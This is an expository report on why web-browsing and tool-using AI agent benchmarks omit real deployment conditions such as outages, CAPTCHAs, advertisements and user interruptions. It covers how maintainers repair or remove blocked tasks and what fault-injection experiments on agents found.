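# Why benchmarks for tool-using and web-browsing AI agents miss deployment conditions: server failures, user interruptions, CAPTCHAs and injected advertisements

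## How agents are tested and which conditions the tests leave out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools or operating a computer. To book a hotel, for example, an agent has to search, compare options, fill in forms and pay, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Researchers and companies test agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a procedure for checking whether the agent succeeded. They usually report a success rate, the share of tasks whose final result passes the check.

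Most benchmarks test agents under easier conditions than those of ordinary use. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), whose tool *WAREX* adds failures to existing web benchmarks, name three assumptions that designers commonly make: servers and networks never fail, nobody tampers with the pages, and the sites never change. A fourth assumption, not on their list, is that the user gives a single instruction and then says nothing more while waiting.

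### One booking, step by step

One task in *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) takes place on Staynb, a copy of Airbnb. The agent must book the last place the user stayed in London with at least 4.5 stars, for 12 to 14 December, and message the landlord with a reminder of the earlier stay.

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, opens the browser, gives the model a description of the current page, carries out the action the model writes, and ends the run at a step limit. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) states. A tool call is a request from the agent to outside software, such as a database or a booking service. The London task needs a browsing agent, which reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser.

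The model can receive a web page as a picture, as text, or as both. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a screenshot with numbered borders around most buttons, links and text boxes, so that the model can reply with the number of the item to click. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave its own agents the accessibility tree, a text outline that lists each element's role, wording and properties. For example, the model presses a button listed as "[1582] Add to Cart" by writing "click [1582]". On Booking.com, the *WebVoyager* agent completed 43.2 percent of tasks with screenshots and 2.3 percent with the accessibility tree alone. He and colleagues attribute the gap to calendars and similar controls, whose text outlines are long and hard to follow.

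In the London task, the model receives the home page and outputs a click on the user's past trips. The harness performs the click and sends back the new page. The model finds the right stay, and the harness opens it. This exchange repeats for the dates, the reservation and the message to the landlord.

Zhou and colleagues write this loop down formally. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from the instruction $i$, the current observation $o_t$ and the history so far. The site then moves to its next state,

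$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is deterministic: the same action in the same state always leads to the same page. The instruction $i$ has no time index, because it never changes. Both features are harmless in a laboratory, and both fail on the open web.

### Tests on copies of websites

WebArena and REAL are self-hosted benchmarks, in which the agent works on copies of websites that the testers run and can reset. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues built an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a back office for managing a store, and filled them with data from real sites of the same kind. A script returns every site to the same starting state. WebArena has no hotel site, so the closest of its 812 tasks to a booking is placing an order in the shop.

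WebArena checks an agent's answer to a question against a stored answer. The check may require an exact match, look for required words, or use a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. For tasks that change something on the site, such as placing an order or posting to a forum, a small program inspects the site, often its database, to check that the order or post exists. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to report that. *WebArena Verified*, a later audit of all 812 tasks, tightened many of these checks.

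REAL consists of 112 tasks on eleven copies of well-known consumer sites. Prices, availability and dates are constant, and the user is already logged in. The designers removed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. When the agent signals that it has finished, the harness compares the site's stored data before and after the run, and the changes must exactly match a list of expected entries. For the London task, that would mean a reservation for the right place and nights. A language model grades any written answer against a rubric, and a task that combines an action with a question must pass both checks.

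Checking stored data is useful because an agent's closing message is poor evidence that it completed the task. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Tests on real websites

A live-web benchmark sends the agent to real public sites, which the testers do not control. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 such sites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Booking.com, and the agent gets at most 15 steps per task. One task asks for the cheapest room in Jakarta for two adults for three nights from 1 January. The agent from He and colleagues returned a room at US$14.

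WebVoyager tests agents on live websites such as Booking.com, where outsiders can't inspect the database and the cheapest room may change from one day to the next. It provides answers considered stable in the short term for only 22.3 percent of its tasks. It therefore measures success mainly by human judgement. People look through all the screenshots and actions of a run and decide whether the agent completed the task. On 300 tasks, the language model GPT-4V agreed with the human verdict 85.3 percent of the time.

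WebVoyager's agent encounters floating advertisements, pop-ups and redesigns as they occur, but He and colleagues left out websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA. The Jakarta task also ends with a price rather than a reservation. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager's tasks and noticed that even those worded "book a hotel" are often meant only as searches. *CAP* (2026), a newer live-web benchmark that spans 108 websites, also excludes real purchases and emails. None of these benchmarks therefore covers a whole booking under real conditions. WebVoyager's agent uses the real Booking.com but stops before paying, while REAL's agent completes the reservation on a site that fails only when the testers break it.

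### Where the booking would go wrong

Suppose the London task ran on the real web. The agent opens the list of past trips and gets a server error. A person would refresh the page, and Kara and colleagues expect the same of an agent. On the second try, the page loads without some of its JavaScript, the code that makes its controls work, so the date picker is missing or does nothing. If the agent doesn't recognise that the page is broken, it may conclude that the place has no free nights and tell the user so.

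A site's bot detection may show the agent a CAPTCHA. The WebVoyager agent respects these checks and looks for the information elsewhere. This is workable for finding a hotel price in Jakarta, but not for making a reservation on the user's own account, where the agent should probably stop and ask the user to complete the check. WebVoyager's design rules out human help during a run, so an agent would gain nothing by asking for it.

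After the CAPTCHA, an advertisement covers the button that confirms the reservation. The advertisement hides the button in a screenshot, but an accessibility tree may still list it, so an agent reading the tree may press it without any sign that something is in the way. Then, with the payment form half complete, the user writes that it is the wrong weekend and the agent should stop. WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager don't test this kind of interruption because they give the instruction once, at the start.

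In WebArena's notation, server errors, broken pages, CAPTCHAs and advertisements all mean that the next state $s_{t+1}$ no longer depends only on the current state $s_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$. If the user changes the request partway through, the fixed intent $i$ becomes $i_t$, which can vary over time. The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. A server error on the search page requires only a refresh, but the same error just after the agent has confirmed a booking leaves it unclear whether a reservation exists, and clicking again may create a second one.

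### Why designers hold conditions constant

Much of this is deliberate. Zhou and colleagues chose copies of websites because CAPTCHAs, unpredictable edits and configuration changes on live sites make it hard to compare agents fairly over time. Later evidence supports their concern. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, cite a finding that nearly half the original tasks in Mind2Web, an early collection of tasks from real sites, went out of date within two years. *CAP* warns that its own scores will drift. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), even change itself is inconvenient to study on live sites, because redesigns unfold over long periods and the correct answers may change in the meantime. Garg and colleagues also cite the risk and expense of letting agents make payments on real sites.

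If one agent hits an outage and another doesn't, part of the gap between their scores is luck. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare a controlled benchmark to a wind tunnel, where engineers compare two wing shapes by testing both in the same airflow. Akkil and colleagues try to separate the agent's errors from outside events on live sites by setting rules for testers. Testers may solve a CAPTCHA by hand on a site that the task needs, and may retry after an outage, but may not retry after the agent's own mistake. These rules isolate the agent's errors, but they also remove from the score events that a user would have to deal with.

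Zhu and colleagues themselves stress that the wind tunnel's measurements hold under the tested conditions and guarantee nothing under others. Controlled tests can also include difficult conditions. A fair comparison requires every agent to face the same conditions, which can include the same server error at the same step. REAL has optional settings for slow responses and for faults such as a failed ride booking. Yuan and colleagues build pop-ups, cookie prompts and network delays into the sites they generate. The need for repeatability therefore explains why designers left the live web, but it doesn't explain why so many of the copied sites have so few disruptions.

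Benchmarks may leave out these conditions partly because early agents failed most tasks even without them. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues' best agent completed 14.41 percent of WebArena's tasks, compared with 78.24 percent for people, so adding faults would have made little difference. That reason is weaker now. Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, completed 75.9 percent of tasks on Yuan and colleagues' noisier sites. The two figures come from different tasks and are not directly comparable, but agents now succeed often enough that faults could cause many additional failures.

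### Three complaints about scores

Critics of benchmarks that leave out disruptions such as server failures tend to treat three complaints as one: that scores are too high, that agents are ranked in the wrong order, and that the tests measure the wrong behaviour. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Whether scores are too high is partly arithmetic. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share $s_0$ of tasks in calm conditions and on a share $s_c$ when condition $c$ strikes, and that a share $p_c$ of tasks in real use meet that condition. If each task meets at most one such condition, and the tasks are otherwise alike, the benchmark overstates success by

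$$\sum_c p_c\,(s_0 - s_c).$$

If a hypothetical agent's score falls from 60 percent to 30 percent on tasks with server errors, a benchmark without those errors overstates its score in use by 1.5 points when one task in twenty has an error, and by 15 points when half do. Kara and colleagues ran the same agents with and without faults and found large drops, which is evidence about the size of the drop, $s_0 - s_c$. They chose how often the faults occurred, so estimates of $p_c$, the share of tasks affected in deployment, have to come from records of agents in use.

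Some errors lower scores instead. In *WebArena Verified*, the repaired checks reduced the number of runs wrongly marked as failures by about 11 percent for the one agent tested. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

If a disturbance lowers every agent's score equally, their ranking doesn't change. If agent A leads agent B by $d$ points in calm conditions, B overtakes it in deployment only if A's losses, weighted by $p_c$, exceed B's by more than $d$. A wide lead is therefore more likely to survive than a narrow one. Evidence on whether rankings hold is mixed so far. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tests coding agents on programs that have been altered without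 changing their behaviour. Success fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but the order of the models stayed the same in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, only two models swapped places, and they had started 0.2 points apart. In *StressWeb* (2026), however, some models that did well on clean websites lost more than others when the testers disturbed the sites. Altered code is a mild disturbance compared with a server failure, so the coding result is only weak evidence that browsing agents would keep their ranking.

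A benchmark can leave important behaviour untested even if adding server failures and interruptions would not change its scores. A user cares whether the agent recognises a broken page, checks for an existing reservation before paying again, and stops when asked. These situations never arise in a test without failures or interruptions, so even a score of 100 percent would not show how the agent handles them.

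*SSCBench* (2026) explains why adding faults does not fully solve this. For example, a tool might return the same wrong room price in two runs. In one run, a later page shows the right price and the agent ignores it, while in the other, no later page shows it. Both runs end in the same bad booking, so they count the same in a success rate, even though only the first agent had a chance to catch the mistake. To tell them apart, someone has to go through the record of each run and work out what the agent could have known at each step, which is slower than comparing success rates and leaves more room for dispute.

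## What benchmark maintainers removed or repaired

When a website blocks an agent during a test, the testers have to decide whether to count it as a failure by the agent or a defect in the test. Maintainers' repair logs and published audits record many of these decisions, so they are good evidence of which real conditions testers have treated as defects. They are weaker evidence of how often users meet those conditions, because maintainers log what broke their tests and don't see what happens to users.

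### The OSWorld repair

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or finding a rental car. The agent controls a virtual machine, a computer that runs as software, and a script checks the machine's final state. Most tasks need only the programs on that machine, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, estimates that about 10 percent rely on live data from websites.

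OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking its tasks before releasing it in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and others still reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, announced the repaired version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) and reported that a team of about ten people had spent roughly two months fixing the problems.

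Some of the 300 problems were ambiguous instructions, such as "fill all blank cells", which could mean the whole sheet or one range. Others were checkers that rejected correct work, for example when an agent wrote a different formula that gave the same result. The problems relevant to this report came from real websites and slow software.

Google's search page and several shopping sites identified the agent as a robot and refused to serve it. The car-rental site Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs after OSWorld's release, connections to the games shop Steam timed out, and NBA.com restricted access by location. XLANG Lab added proxies, intermediate servers that make a request appear to come from a different address. Where a site's defences were too strong, the team moved the task to a similar site, so a ticket search on SeatGeek became one on Ticketek. The team also began to build simulated pages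 to replace some real sites, which it had not finished by July 2025. (OSWorld 2.0, a later version, has self-hosted sites.)

Other sites had changed their pages. Speedtest.net, for instance, had removed the button for exporting results, which changed a task that depended on it. The team rewrote checkers to use the page's URL instead of its internal structure, accepted approximate matches, and flagged the tasks most likely to break again. It also extended the permitted booking dates from four months ahead to eight or more.

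Most of the timing failures happened while the test was being set up. In one task, the agent has to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. Before the agent starts, a script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer is still loading, the key presses have no effect, and the agent begins with the cursor in the wrong place. On newly started cloud machines, LibreOffice could take a minute to open. The team made the script wait for the file and adjusted the pauses for different machines.

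Some of these repairs reduce realism more than others. A looser checker leaves the agent on the redesigned page, so the agent still has to cope with the redesign. Waiting for Writer to load fixes a fault that occurred before the agent had done anything. Proxies and substitute sites change the agent's surroundings so that the block no longer occurs, though someone who wants tickets on SeatGeek would still encounter it.

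The maintainers were open about their motive. OSWorld's *Community* page includes a question about how to configure a proxy so that websites don't identify the agent as a bot, which would lower its score. OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline* tells testers to switch off two-step verification because a request for a phone code would make the set-up fail, though many people who give an agent access to their Google account will have it switched on. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site also lets testers leave out eight Google Drive tasks because of their "network dependencies", and most do.

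The repair also made scores harder to compare over time. XLANG Lab wrote that it had mainly changed checkers, to keep old and new scores comparable. Epoch AI found that the July update had also affected most task instructions, and that the maintainers had since changed about another 10 percent. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, agents' scores rise even though the agents have not improved. About 10 percent of the tasks still had serious errors when Epoch AI reviewed them. Tasks that rely on live websites can also break later. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The checker looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

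### How teams score blocked tasks

OSWorld has maintainers, but WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, so every team that uses WebVoyager makes its own repairs. For their 2026 audit, Akkil and colleagues had two people review each of the 643 tasks, and found more than 75 with fixed dates, many of which had passed. Teams had moved these dates forward by different amounts, often without saying how. The new date affects a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it.

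Akkil and colleagues also compared how eleven published evaluations had used the benchmark. The teams that built the early browsing agents Wilbur and Agent-E counted CAPTCHAs and outages as failures. The auditors could not determine how the other evaluations counted them. Several teams had removed tasks: three for Convergence's agent, eight for Skyvern, 55 for Browser Use, and an unknown number for Google's Project Mariner. The auditors judged many of Browser Use's 55 "impossible" tasks to be difficult but possible. Some of the auditors had built Agent-E, one of the agents compared, but other teams' reports support the overall findings.

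Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, says that the security company Cloudflare sometimes blocked the agent, but does not say how those runs were scored. *Surfer 2* (2025) used 590 tasks, rotated proxies, and sent every task that needed Google to Bing instead. Google kept 559 tasks for its Gemini 2.5 model and warned that self-reported results are hard to compare.

The rule for scoring blocked tasks can reverse the ranking of two agents without any change in what they do. In an invented example, agent A attempts 100 tasks, a CAPTCHA stops it on 10, and it completes 63 of the other 90. It scores 63 percent if blocked tasks count as failures and 70 percent if the testers remove them. Agent B, tested on another network, also attempts 100 tasks, but CAPTCHAs stop it on only two, and it completes 65 of the other 98. B leads by 65 percent to 63 under the first rule and trails by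 66 percent to 70 under the second.

More generally, if sites block a share $b$ of tasks and the agent completes a share $s$ of the rest, the two scores are

$$(1-b)\,s \quad\text{and}\quad s,$$

and they differ by $bs$. The same blocks therefore cost a good agent more points than a poor one. With one task in ten blocked, the rules differ by three points for an agent that completes 30 percent of the rest, and by nine points for one that completes 90 percent. As agents improve, the unstated rule matters more.

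*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the team's agents scored 60.3 percent on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2 percent on the 536 left after the team removed 107. The team removed 48 tasks that earlier teams had treated as impossible, 16 with outdated wording, and 43 on the Cambridge Dictionary site, where a Cloudflare check appeared on nearly every visit. If the agent failed all 43 dictionary tasks, restoring only those would give 371 successes in 579 tasks, or 64.1 percent. The Cloudflare check would then account for about five points of the nine-point difference, and the impossible and outdated tasks for about four.

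Blocking also varies widely between tests. Zunic reported that Browser Use completed 91 percent of its tasks on the same dictionary site. Pham-Dinh and colleagues later used Browser Use as their harness, from a different network, and could rarely get into the site. Comparing the two agents' results there would mostly measure how the site handled their browsers.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed tasks because of their website or wording, regardless of whether an agent had solved them. Zunic describes a less neutral correction, in which people rechecked the runs that an unreliable automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had marked as successful. If a grader wrongly fails five of 100 tasks and wrongly passes another five, correcting only the false failures raises the score to five points above the true figure.

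### Operator's 87 percent and 68.6 percent

The best-known disagreement over a WebVoyager score concerns Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gave Operator's success rate as 87 percent. Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6 percent on Emergence WebVoyager, their revised version of the benchmark. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the 18.4-point gap to real conditions.

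The two evaluations differed partly in their tasks. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) states that the company removed 35 broken tasks and used the rest. Akkil and colleagues rebuilt the set, which then had 535 tasks. They judged about 15 percent of the original tasks too easy, because a language model could answer them from memory or with a single search, and replaced such tasks with harder ones. If Operator had completed all of the easy tasks but only half of their replacements, that change alone would have lowered its score by about 7.5 points.

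The auditors also required agents to finish each task on the website named in the instruction. In the original benchmark, an agent that gets stuck on a recipe site can finish the task on another site, but the revised one counts that as a failure. This change probably matters most on difficult sites such as Booking.com, where Operator completed 35 percent of tasks, compared with all of them on Apple's site.

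The grading also differed, with OpenAI using GPT-4o as an automatic judge and the auditors using people. A separate test suggests how much this can change a score. *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduces a small browsing agent of the same name, reports a WebVoyager score of 73.5 percent with GPT-4o as the judge. When the browser-hosting company Browserbase had people grade the agent on the same set of tasks, the score was 62 percent.

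The auditors allowed human help with CAPTCHAs and retries after outages, which can only have raised Operator's score. OpenAI's notes don't mention a rule for either. So the 18.4 points do not measure the effect of CAPTCHAs, and without the help the auditors' figure might have been lower still. Measuring that effect would require running the same tasks twice with the same grader and allowing help in only one of the runs.

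A third result suggests that the grader does not explain the whole gap. *Fara-7B* reports that computer-use-preview, a model OpenAI offers to developers for the same kind of work, scored 70.9 percent with GPT-4o as the judge. That score is far closer to the auditors' figure than to OpenAI's.

| Tested by | Tasks | Grader | Rule for blocks and outages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 643, less 35 removed | GPT-4o | none stated | 87% |
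| *Fara-7B* (computer-use-preview) | about 595, some with new dates | GPT-4o | up to five restarts after browser errors | 70.9% |
| Akkil and colleagues | 535, partly new | people | human help with CAPTCHAs, retries after outages | 68.6% |

Even the two GPT-4o-graded results, which are 16 points apart, come from tests with different settings. OpenAI allowed 200 steps and ran the test in Operator's own browser, while the Fara-7B team allowed 100 steps, used hosted browsers and ran its tests about nine months later. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. OpenAI had warned that results on the benchmark may not be comparable, because teams ran it at different times and removed different tasks.

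### Simulated tools

Researchers who test agents on tools rather than websites had the same problem earlier. ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark, gave language models thousands of public APIs to call. An API lets one program request data or actions from another, such as a weather service or a flight search. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested these APIs in early 2024 and found that only 44.4 percent of calls succeeded. Other calls failed because the API had expired, the network failed or authorisation was refused. The team then disabled some of the working tools on purpose, and the models' scores fell considerably.

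One repair was to put a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. When the agent makes a call, the server first looks for a stored reply to an identical request. If it has none, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 writes a plausible reply from the API's documentation and up to five real examples, and the server stores the result for next time. The simulated reply doesn't have to be accurate, so a simulated weather service can return any reasonable temperature.

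This made the scores stable. With half of the tested tools disabled, the models did about as well as before, because the server replaced the missing replies. The team wanted that stability for comparing models, but it makes the benchmark less informative for users, since an agent that calls a dead service in StableToolBench usually gets a normal-looking answer and has no outage to notice, report or work around. Guo and colleagues did keep some error replies among the stored ones for realism.

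The maintainers also removed questions that a panel of three language models judged unsolvable, which left 765 of the 1,100 test questions. On a sample that people had labelled, these models judged solvability correctly 71 to 82 percent of the time, so the panel probably discarded some questions that a good agent could have answered.

A successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), separated agent errors from outside faults more sharply. It trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 APIs from records of real requests and replies. It filtered out failed calls, including those caused by temporary unavailability, but kept about 10,000 failures caused by missing or incorrect parameters. The simulator therefore learned to return errors for malformed requests but had few, if any, examples of outages to learn from.

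*LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that most tool-use benchmarks rely on simulated APIs because real ones are unstable. *ParaTool* (2026) still uses one such benchmark, StableToolBench, to compare methods.

### Agent skill and users' conditions

The argument for these removals and repairs is that a benchmark should measure the agent. If Budget.com blocks the agent at the front page, the test cannot show whether it could have chosen the right car. The two results on the dictionary site also suggest that being blocked is not a stable property of the model. The rules that Akkil and colleagues set for testers serve the same purpose.

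The tests may cause some of the blocks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues saw bot checks become more frequent as more requests came from one address, and on one benchmark they waited two minutes between runs on the same site to limit this. A person booking one hotel sends far less traffic than a team running hundreds of tasks, so counting every block as a failure could overstate $p_c$, the share of real tasks affected, from the previous section.

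This defence depends on where the agent runs. An agent in a customer's own browser, on a home IP address, may well face fewer checks than it would in a test. But Skyvern, which makes the agent of that name, objects that most benchmark runs use local browsers with relatively trusted IP addresses, whereas agents in production will run in the cloud. For those agents, a test with clean addresses or good proxies would understate the problem. If a team uses rotating proxies, its score also partly reflects how well the proxies work.

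A more serious objection is that the repairs remove behaviour along with the failures. OpenAI trained its agent to turn to the user when it meets a CAPTCHA, according to the company's launch page. Yet for OSWorld, OpenAI told the agent that nobody would be watching and not to ask for confirmation, and for WebArena it told the agent not to ask the user anything. These instructions make sense in an automatic test, where nobody is there to reply, but they discouraged something OpenAI wanted the agent to do in use, so the scores cannot show whether the agent does it well.

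Restarting failed runs has a similar effect. In the tests for *Fara-7B*, if a dropped connection or a page that failed to load ended a run, the harness started again in a fresh browser, up to five times. That is reasonable when the task is to look up a price, but a fresh browser doesn't undo a payment, so an agent restarted after paying could pay twice.

*WebGym* (2026), a collection of web tasks for training agents, applies the same filtering. It detects when a site's defences caused a failure and stops drawing tasks from sites that often block the agent. This saves computing time, but agents trained on the remaining tasks get less practice at recognising a block.

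Maintainers seem right to remove or repair tasks when the test itself is faulty. Nothing useful is lost by dropping a search for a hotel room on a past date or fixing a checker that rejects correct answers. Such faults can be common. Of 100 live-web tasks examined in *WebFovea* (2026), 13 had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition. Removing tasks because a site is blocked or unavailable is defensible when the aim is to compare two models, provided the testers choose the tasks without looking at the results. It is much harder to defend when a company uses the remaining score to tell customers how often its agent will succeed. Publishing scores with and without these tasks, as Pham-Dinh and colleagues did, would serve both purposes with little extra work.

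Testers can also keep the obstacle and change what counts as success. WebTailBench, the benchmark released with *Fara-7B*, gives full credit when an agent correctly reports that something outside its control, such as a sold-out booking, made the task impossible. The same rule could cover a CAPTCHA or an outage, but the checker must confirm that the obstacle was real. Otherwise an agent that met a broken date picker would get full credit for telling the user that the hotel had no free nights.

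## Experiments in which tools return errors, time out or refuse requests

In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose, so they know that the obstacle was real, when it began and whether the agent could have got past it. For an agent that uses tools, this requires one extra piece of software, a layer between the agent and the tools. The layer receives every tool call. It usually forwards the call and returns the tool's reply, but sometimes it returns an error or nothing at all.

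The injected errors imitate those of ordinary web services. A timeout means no reply came within the time allowed. HTTP 500 is the standard code for a fault inside the server, and HTTP 429 means the caller has exceeded a limit on how often it can send requests. If the server refuses the connection, the request doesn't get through. An authorisation error means the service is running but the caller lacks permission. In each case the agent can see that something went wrong, which it can't when a tool returns a plausible but wrong price.

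### Why the length of a fault matters

A transient fault soon clears by itself, so the agent should repeat the call. An intermittent fault comes in bursts, so the agent should wait before retrying, since a quick retry may land in the same burst. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, so the agent should switch to another tool or, if there is none, stop and tell the user. While booking the London stay, for example, an agent should repeat a search that timed out once, wait out a rate limit, and ask the user for help if the saved login no longer works.

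The error message often doesn't show how long the fault will last. HTTP 500 can come from a server that will be fine in a second or from one that has crashed for the weekend. The agent has to find out by trying, and in an experiment the tester decides how well that works. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry succeeds half the time after a timeout or network error, and never after a refusal of permission. If each retry succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of getting through within $k$ retries is

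$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

An agent that mechanically retries three times gets through 87.5 percent of the time if each retry succeeds with probability $q=0.5$, but wastes three calls if $q=0$. The same habit can look robust or foolish depending on the $q$ the tester chooses, so a score under faults means little without knowing whether the task was still solvable. It also matters whether the harness had already retried before the agent saw any error.

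### Near-perfect scores with faults on one call in five

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The team used 26 of its airline tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified. These tasks involve requests such as changing a booking or issuing a refund.

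The injection layer triggers a fault on 20 percent of calls. Of these faults, 30 percent are timeouts, 25 percent are server errors, 20 percent are rate limits and 15 percent are network failures such as refused connections. The remaining 10 percent are truncated replies (5), malformed replies (3) and empty replies (2). The team then compares accuracy with faults, $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$, to accuracy without them, $\text{Acc}_0$:

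$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right).$$

An agent that completes 60 percent of tasks normally and 54 percent under faults scores 0.9.

Most models scored close to 1.0 on τ-bench and nearly as high on GAIA. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on GAIA*, a dashboard that accompanies the paper, lists scores of 0.99 for an agent with 74.7 percent accuracy, 0.93 for one with 62.4 percent, and 1.00 for one with only 29.9 percent. Two agents with accuracies of 22 and 20 percent scored 0.81 and 0.87. For the agent at 22 percent, a score of 0.81 means about seven fewer correct answers out of 165.

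Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. An agent that faults don't affect will still do slightly better in some runs and slightly worse in others. Because the measure is capped at 1, it records the declines but not the improvements, so if anything it makes agents look a little less robust than they are.

Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* concludes that models "tolerate real infrastructure faults". The faults were simulated, however, and most of them probably never reached the model. Rabanser and colleagues write that the agent may retry a failed call up to three times, but in their pseudocode the injection layer does the retrying. After triggering a fault, it tries the call again with a 30 percent chance of success, then 50 percent, then 70 percent, pausing for a few tenths of a second in between. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail:

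$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

If the experiments followed the pseudocode, automatic retries cut the share of calls that returned an error to the agent from 20 percent to about 2 percent. Over ten calls, an agent would have a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 89 percent without the retries. The agent could also get past almost any error by repeating the call, because each new call has a 98 percent chance of working. Even the simulated rate limits clear within a second, whereas a real one might last a minute or more.

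The result still has some value, because a well-built harness in deployment would also retry automatically, and the experiment suggests that brief faults do little harm to agents running in one. But it is better evidence about automatic retries than about the judgement of the 15 models. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that the faults they tested cover only a limited part of what agents encounter in use.

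### Large losses when the fault never clears

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found that the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when they injected faults. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as place search and directions, to any agent that follows the standard. The team injected the faults through a layer between the agent and the server, so the method works with different agents without changes to either side.

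To choose the faults, the team collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads. Of the 13,824 threads that described a usable type of failure, 91.3 percent concerned permanent faults, 8.0 percent intermittent ones and 0.75 percent transient ones. About 71 percent were explicit errors. Few people file a bug report about a timeout that cleared on the second try, so these shares don't measure how often each fault occurs across calls. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this reporting bias and call their mix of faults a stress profile.

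The layer randomly draws a fault in these proportions when the agent makes its first tool call. A transient fault affects one call. An intermittent fault stays active for about four calls on average and has at most a 10 percent chance of affecting each one. A permanent fault affects the first call and every later one, whichever tool the agent chooses.

That last rule largely explains the result. Each of the 25 tasks uses a single MCP server, and about 73 percent of draws are permanent faults that return only errors or no reply. In those runs, the agent gets no information from any tool, even if it retries or switches to another tool on the same server, so it can only answer from memory or admit that it is stuck. The losses by task fit this explanation. A unit-conversion task, which a model can do without tools, lost 19 percent of its score, while a task about current trends in games lost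 97 percent.

The team ran two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses: the planning loop of the benchmark MCP-Bench, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. None of the harnesses retries a failed tool call automatically, so the model decides what to do next. In the MCP-Bench loop, which prompts the model for a new plan each round, the model called a different tool after 68 percent of failures, called the same tool again after 21 percent, and stopped calling tools after 11 percent. In the other two harnesses, it stopped calling tools after 44 to 49 percent of failures. The harness seems to affect what an agent does after an error, but the evidence that it changes the final score is weak.

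In the reasoning the team examined, the models never identified a fault as permanent. They usually guessed that they had used the wrong parameters and tried a variation. One agent looking up car prices noted that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could stop, but it kept trying until it ran out of turns. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12 calls.

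The grading overstates the losses in some runs and understates them in others. A maps agent scored zero when it told the user that its search tool was unavailable and offered to try another approach, though that is close to the best response to a permanent fault. A unit-conversion agent that never called a tool scored 9.3. The 60 percent fall therefore doesn't show how often agents behaved badly.

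No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with injection switched on, in 29 of them because the agent made no tool call. Excluding all 55 raises the loss from 60 to 67 percent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) does exclude such runs, keeping 1,694 of 1,920 for analysis. Its faults aimed at one particular tool occurred in only about three-quarters of the runs meant to have them. Excluding the other runs gives a cleaner measure of a fault's effect, but it also drops runs in which the agent found a way to do without the failing tool.

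### Random rejections and tasks that no agent completed

The simplest design rejects each call at random, which falls between a fault that clears at once and one that never clears. In Yang, Song and colleagues' *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), an agent fills the gaps in a timetable while keeping the whole week within limits on cost, workload and so on. The tools only read stored files, so calls fail only when the testers reject them. The testers rejected 0, 10 or 30 percent of calls. Scores fell noticeably at 10 percent and further at 30 percent, with the largest losses on longer and harder timetables.

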